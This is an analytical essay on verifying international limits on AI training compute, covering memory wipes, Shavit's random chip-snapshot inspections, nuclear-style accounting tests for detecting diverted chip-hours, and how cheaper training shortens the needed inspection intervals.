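Memory wipes are a way to check whether a server is keeping a secret model between declared jobs. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the first tests at Amodo Design, the company that hosted the H200 in the current-sensor experiments. The team first overwrote more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached disk. It then measured how quickly an H200 and a server processor could generate the data needed for a wipe.

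The team estimated from these measurements that wiping the working memory of one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 over a full wipe. The team corrected these figures after leaving out part of the security requirement in its first calculation.

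A daily wipe of 43 minutes would use 3% of the fleet's chip-hours, about as many as a secret run at the treaty's limit. A 24-hour wipe every ten days would use 10%. The party would also have to wipe all connected machines at once, because otherwise it could move secret data from one to another. The team has not yet wiped a cluster or tested the method against someone trying to keep data. Even a successful wipe would not show what the chips had been used for in the previous hours.

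### A trial with a known amount of hidden work

The most useful missing number is the share of a real cluster's chip-hours that verifiers cannot explain when the operator is honest. A trial could measure it on a cluster of at least a thousand chips running its normal mix of training and inference. The verifiers would have power meters on chips, racks and the whole building, taps on the network, and a small trusted cluster for re-execution. In each ten-day period, a separate team would secretly use 0%, 1%, 3% or 5% of the chip-hours for undeclared training, and the verifiers would report how many chip-hours they could not explain. The hiding team should know how the monitoring works and be free to adapt.

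Under the formula nuclear inspectors use, a verifier needs a standard deviation of about 0.9% of the hours to have a 95% chance of detecting a 3% diversion with 5% false alarms. Data from about thirty periods without diversion would establish the standard deviation to within roughly a third. Testing several clusters at once could save time and might show that a method works well in one data centre and poorly in another.

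The organisers should also repeat the trial on a cluster about ten times as large. Random errors on individual chips mostly cancel out in a bigger fleet, but a wrong estimate of utilisation affects all the chips in the same way, so that error doesn't shrink.

If the verifiers reliably noticed a 3% diversion, they could expect to detect a secret run at the draft treaty's limit in a fleet of 100,000 chips within ten days. If they could not distinguish even a 5% diversion from honest variation, states that wanted to limit training would have to rely more on whistleblowers, keep large clusters switched off, or restrict the connections between chips so that the clusters could not train large models.

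## Whether slow diversion escapes detection

A verifier that reliably notices a 3% diversion within ten days could still miss a party that diverts 1% for years. Whether going slowly helps the party depends on the kind of evidence the verifier collects. If the verifier inspects chips at random for traces of a forbidden run, going slowly gains the party almost nothing, because a slower run leaves its traces for longer. If the verifier adds up chip-hours, going slowly can help a great deal, because every total contains some error.

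### Shavit's inspection model

The argument that diverting compute slowly doesn't help evade detection comes from an early design for checking training runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip's firmware save snapshots of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. In a large cluster, this part is a small slice of the model, but it is almost unique to one training run. The chip stores a hash of the slice, and the owner keeps the slice itself along with the run's data, code and settings.

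An inspector later picks chips at random from the register, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. The owner must then produce a training record that leads to each snapshot, and a trusted cluster re-executes parts of it. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose that run. The number of chips to inspect is

**s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × (T<sub>m</sub> ÷ T)**

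- *s* is the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period.
- *T<sub>m</sub>* is the length of a monitoring period in days.
- *p* is the chance of detection the verifier wants.
- *H* is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- *a* is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the party owns.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

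A run of size *H* needs *H* ÷ *aT* chips, and dividing by *C* gives their share of the fleet. The term with *e* is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in a monitoring period. Multiplying that share by that chance gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. The two logarithms convert this probability into a number of inspections, as in the sampling of missing chips, and the last factor spreads the inspections over the run.

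Shavit worked out examples for a 90% chance of detection, with 30-day monitoring periods and one snapshot per chip every ten days. The table gives the results for a fleet of 100,000 H100s at full utilisation and runs that last a year.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 24,300 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 |
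| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 |

Ten chips among 100,000 are hard to find, but about 64 inspections a month are enough to catch a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Shavit also considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of that size anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

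Shavit's model guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit *H*. A snapshot saved before a run passes *H* doesn't prove a violation, because the party could still have stopped in time. To catch runs by the time they reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the verifier would have to set *H* at half that. It would then need about 15,300 inspections a year at full utilisation, or 6,100 at 40%, because a less efficient run occupies more chips.

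### Using fewer chips for longer

Suppose a party uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run that takes one month. If every chip involved holds a snapshot, 45 random inspections that month have a 90.1% chance of finding at least one of those chips. If the party instead uses 500 chips for ten months, each inspection is only a tenth as likely to find a chip used in the run. But at 45 inspections a month, inspectors make 450 in total, and their chance of finding at least one such chip is 89.5%.

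Shavit tested runs that initially used up to 20% of the fleet, stretching them by up to 100 times. The chance of detection fell by less than 5% in every case. In the worst case, it fell from 90% to about 87%.

Hurrying doesn't help the party avoid detection either. Finishing a 30-day run in three days takes ten times as many chips. Each chip's chance of having saved a snapshot falls from 95% to 26%, but because more chips are involved, an inspector who comes after the run is 2.7 times as likely to pick one with evidence.

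These results hold only if the verifier keeps inspecting at the same rate throughout the run, the snapshots stay readable, and the register includes every chip. Each snapshot must also show whether a chip is being diverted, with no false positives or false negatives. The amount of computing that counts as dangerous must stay the same however long the party takes.

Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the firmware, and hoped that inspectors would see the damage. The firmware also couldn't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Later designs rely less on the chip. In Baker and colleagues' design, records kept by the chip are only one of six layers of verification. Their compute accounting and the traffic hashes in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*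 both use devices outside the chip.

The sampling argument still applies when the verifier checks pieces of work instead of chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to audit an AI provider by re-executing randomly chosen blocks of a computation. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 1% of the blocks gives about a 65% chance of catching a false one. If the provider spreads the same 100 false blocks over 10,000, checking 1% still gives about a 63% chance.

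### Small losses in uncertain totals

A total of chip-hours is different because no single measurement proves cheating. Suppose the verifier estimates the unexplained share of hours each month, with a random error whose standard deviation is σ, and the party skims a share δ every month. After *n* months the skimmed hours add up to *n*δ. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the total grows only to σ√*n*. The formula that nuclear inspectors use for 95% detection and 5% false alarms requires the loss to be 3.29 times the error, which gives

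**n = (3.29σ ÷ δ)<sup>2</sup>**

The table applies this to 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, with a monthly error of 2%.

| Share of hours skimmed | Months until 95% chance of detection | Secret work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 (two monthly balances) | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3% | 4.8 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1% | 43 | 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 0.5% | 173 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

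Halving the skim makes detection take four times as long, so the party gets twice as much computing before the verifier is likely to notice. But a smaller skim also accumulates computing more slowly. A 1% skim needs about nine and a half months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while a 5% skim needs 58 days. Even so, the 1% skim passes the draft treaty's limit in 29 days, more than three years before the verifier could expect to detect it.

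### Errors that never average out

The formula is too optimistic if the verifier makes the same mistake every month. If the verifier believes that declared work runs at 40% utilisation when the true figure is 41%, the party can divert about 2.4% of its hours undetected for as long as the mistake lasts. Adding more months does not help detect the diversion, because the error grows as fast as the total diverted.

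Nuclear accountants therefore treat random and systematic errors separately, as Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*. If the verifier's systematic error has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the hours, it cannot detect a skim below about 1.6% with the usual probabilities, however long it waits. On the 100,000-chip fleet, skimming 1.6% of the hours would provide 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 18 days.

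The Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan shows how small discrepancies can build up. In January 2003, about 25 years after the plant opened, Japan admitted that it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the plant was estimated to have received. That was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed, and about 25 significant quantities. Japan later attributed most of the gap to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, and reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely. The discrepancy was large by then, but no one could still determine its cause from the old measurements.

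Systematic errors sometimes cancel when a verifier compares two readings from the same instrument. Burr and colleagues note that a loss from a tank of plutonium solution is much easier to detect while the tank is idle than during a transfer, because two readings of its level share an error. A verifier could similarly compare a cluster's unexplained hours before and after a change in its declared work. This would reveal a diversion that started between the two readings, but one that began before the first would look normal.

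Watching for longer also doesn't help if the party can make its secret work look completely normal. In the data centre that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, longer observation helped at first. A test based on power readings detected 44% of the best-disguised training runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. But for 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test was unlikely ever to flag them.

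### Tests for fast and slow losses

The verifier doesn't know when a diversion will start or how long it will last, so it has to choose which months to add together. Burr and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant that closes its books every December. A loss of 3.3 standard deviations within one calendar year has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. If the thief takes the same amount evenly from July to the following June, half falls in each calendar year. Each half has a 50% chance of detection, so the chance of detecting at least one is 75%.

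Sequential tests avoid this weakness by updating their result with every new balance. A simple running total works best if the diversion starts when the counting does and continues at a steady rate. Page's test is more flexible:

**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + latest discrepancy − k)**

The test first rescales the discrepancies so that their normal variation has a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, *k* is often 0.5. Small discrepancies don't accumulate unless they exceed *k* on average. The score can't fall below zero, so a party can't use honest years to offset later diversion. The verifier raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

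The table gives the chance of catching the July-to-June loss, with roughly one false alarm every 20 years.

| Test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Separate calendar-year balances | 75% |
| Page's test | 79% |
| Page's test plus a yearly total | 88% |
| Moving 12-month total | 95% |

The moving total does best because it happens to cover the same length of time as the loss, which a real verifier wouldn't know. Page's test is much better at catching sudden losses. If a loss half as large occurs in one short balance period, Page's test has a 96% chance of detecting it, compared with 50% for the yearly balance.

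No test is best for every pattern of loss. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared two versions of Page's test with the sequential probability ratio test, which checks after each balance whether the data fit a loss better than no loss. They judged each test by how soon it detected a loss and how likely it was to catch an abrupt one. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that detection cannot be both as sensitive and as timely as possible.

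More frequent balances can make a slow loss harder to find if the verifier judges each one separately. Suppose a test on the yearly total would detect a given loss 95% of the time. If the verifier instead runs 12 monthly tests, it must make each one stricter to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% a year. Together, the monthly tests would detect the same loss only about 43% of the time. The verifier should therefore read the meters often but also test the running total.

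American rules for handling weapons-usable nuclear material require separate checks for fast and slow losses. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five "formula kilograms" (5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium) within three working days for the most sensitive material. It also requires trend analysis to look for patterns of loss across many test results. A flow ledger could use Page's test to detect fast losses and totals over one, three and five years to detect slow ones, with thresholds that keep the combined number of false alarms acceptable.

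### How often to check

Nuclear timeliness goals depend on how long a state needs to turn material into a weapon. The equivalent for compute is how long the diverted chips or chip-hours take to perform a forbidden amount of computation. In the 100,000-chip example, 5,000 missing chips and a 5% skim of chip-hours both reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 58 days. A yearly check could come ten months after either had reached that total.

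Monthly inspections would be frequent enough to catch the missing chips at that limit. If the party removes them the day after a visit, the 59 random checks at the next visit have a 95% chance of revealing the loss. By then the chips could have done about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the verifier would have four weeks left to respond. However, 5,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than six days, so even weekly visits would be too infrequent. Moving and reconnecting the chips would take extra time, but the verifier shouldn't count on that delay if the party can prepare the site in advance.

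A smaller theft gives inspectors more time, but they need more checks to notice it:

| Missing chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Checks for 95% detection | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 days | 59 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 299 | 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | about 3,000 | 10 |

About ten random checks a day would therefore be enough at any of these speeds, and about one a day would be enough for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is Shavit's result in another form. These rates give a 95% chance of noticing the loss by the time the work finishes, so a verifier that wants to intervene halfway through needs twice as many checks. Surprise inspections are labour-intensive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, so resident inspectors or remote location checks would make daily checking more practical.

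For skimmed hours, checking more often can't make up for imprecise measurements. With a monthly error of 2%, the verifier needs about 52 days of data to detect a 5% skim, which leaves six days before the party reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Detecting a 1% skim by the time the party reaches that total would require a monthly error of at most 0.94%, and detecting it by 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require at most 0.3%.

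Short intervals do help against sudden diversion. The whole fleet can perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours, which is 1% of a month's running time and too little to detect in a monthly total with a 2% error. If the errors are independent from hour to hour, the error over seven hours would be about 20%. Seven fully unexplained hours would then be five standard deviations from normal. The alarm might still come after the run had finished, so stopping it would require monitoring that can interrupt it.

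### When training gets cheaper

All of these intervals will become too long if training a dangerous model takes less computing each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the factor at about six, or about nine for frontier models alone. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60.

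If a model takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today, 5,000 hidden chips can train it in 58 days. If a year of progress halves the compute needed for an equally capable model, the same chips could train one in 29 days. A sixfold reduction would shorten that to ten days, and a sixtyfold reduction to one. Monthly inspections that were frequent enough when the treaty began could soon be too infrequent to catch a training run.

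More efficient training also weakens the assumption that the forbidden run stays the same size. A party could wait a year instead of stretching its run. If the required compute falls sixfold in that time, the run uses a sixth as many chip-days, and inspections that had a 90% chance of catching it would have about a 32% chance. In Shavit's table, the 771 inspections a year for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to increase to about 4,600 to keep the same chance of detection. Faster chips have the same effect, because a run occupies fewer of them.

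The yearly rates are uncertain, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured gains may come from training at larger scale, and that the estimated rate depends on which older model researchers compare against. A small secret run might therefore benefit less than the headline rates imply. A treaty could also slow progress by restricting research, as *The Closing Window* recommends. Negotiators could still require a review of the compute limit and inspection schedule at least once a year, since either could become outdated within that time.

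### Frequent counts and long records

The stock ledger mainly needs frequent checks. A later count would still reveal stolen chips, but the thief gains more computing each day they go unnoticed. The flow ledger mainly needs long-term records, because slow diversion of chip-hours may become visible only after several years. It also needs a fast alarm for sudden unreported use of much of the fleet.

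Keeping records for a long time can conflict with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties might store sensitive data, such as users' requests, for only a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancy. They estimate that storing usage data for a month adds only around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. The verifier could keep monthly totals and hashes for years after the party deletes the requests. It might still detect a slow diversion from the totals, but it could no longer re-execute the work to find out when the diversion happened. Keeping a small random sample of the data for longer would be a compromise, provided that the verifier chooses the sample.

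How much it would help the verifier to keep records for longer depends on whether the errors in a real data centre are mostly random or mostly systematic, and nobody has published the data needed to tell. Researchers would need monthly figures for unexplained chip-hours from several large clusters over at least two years, and trustworthy logs of what the chips did. If the random error is 2% a month, 24 months of data from one cluster would measure its average bias with a standard error of about 0.4%. That could reveal a bias of 1% but probably not one of 0.5%. The operators should also change their software and declared workloads during the study, because a bias that shifts with every update would be hard to correct. If the errors turned out to be mostly random, the verifier could catch slow diversion by keeping its records for long enough, but if a bias of even 1% persisted, it would need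 better measurements or people willing to report the diversion.
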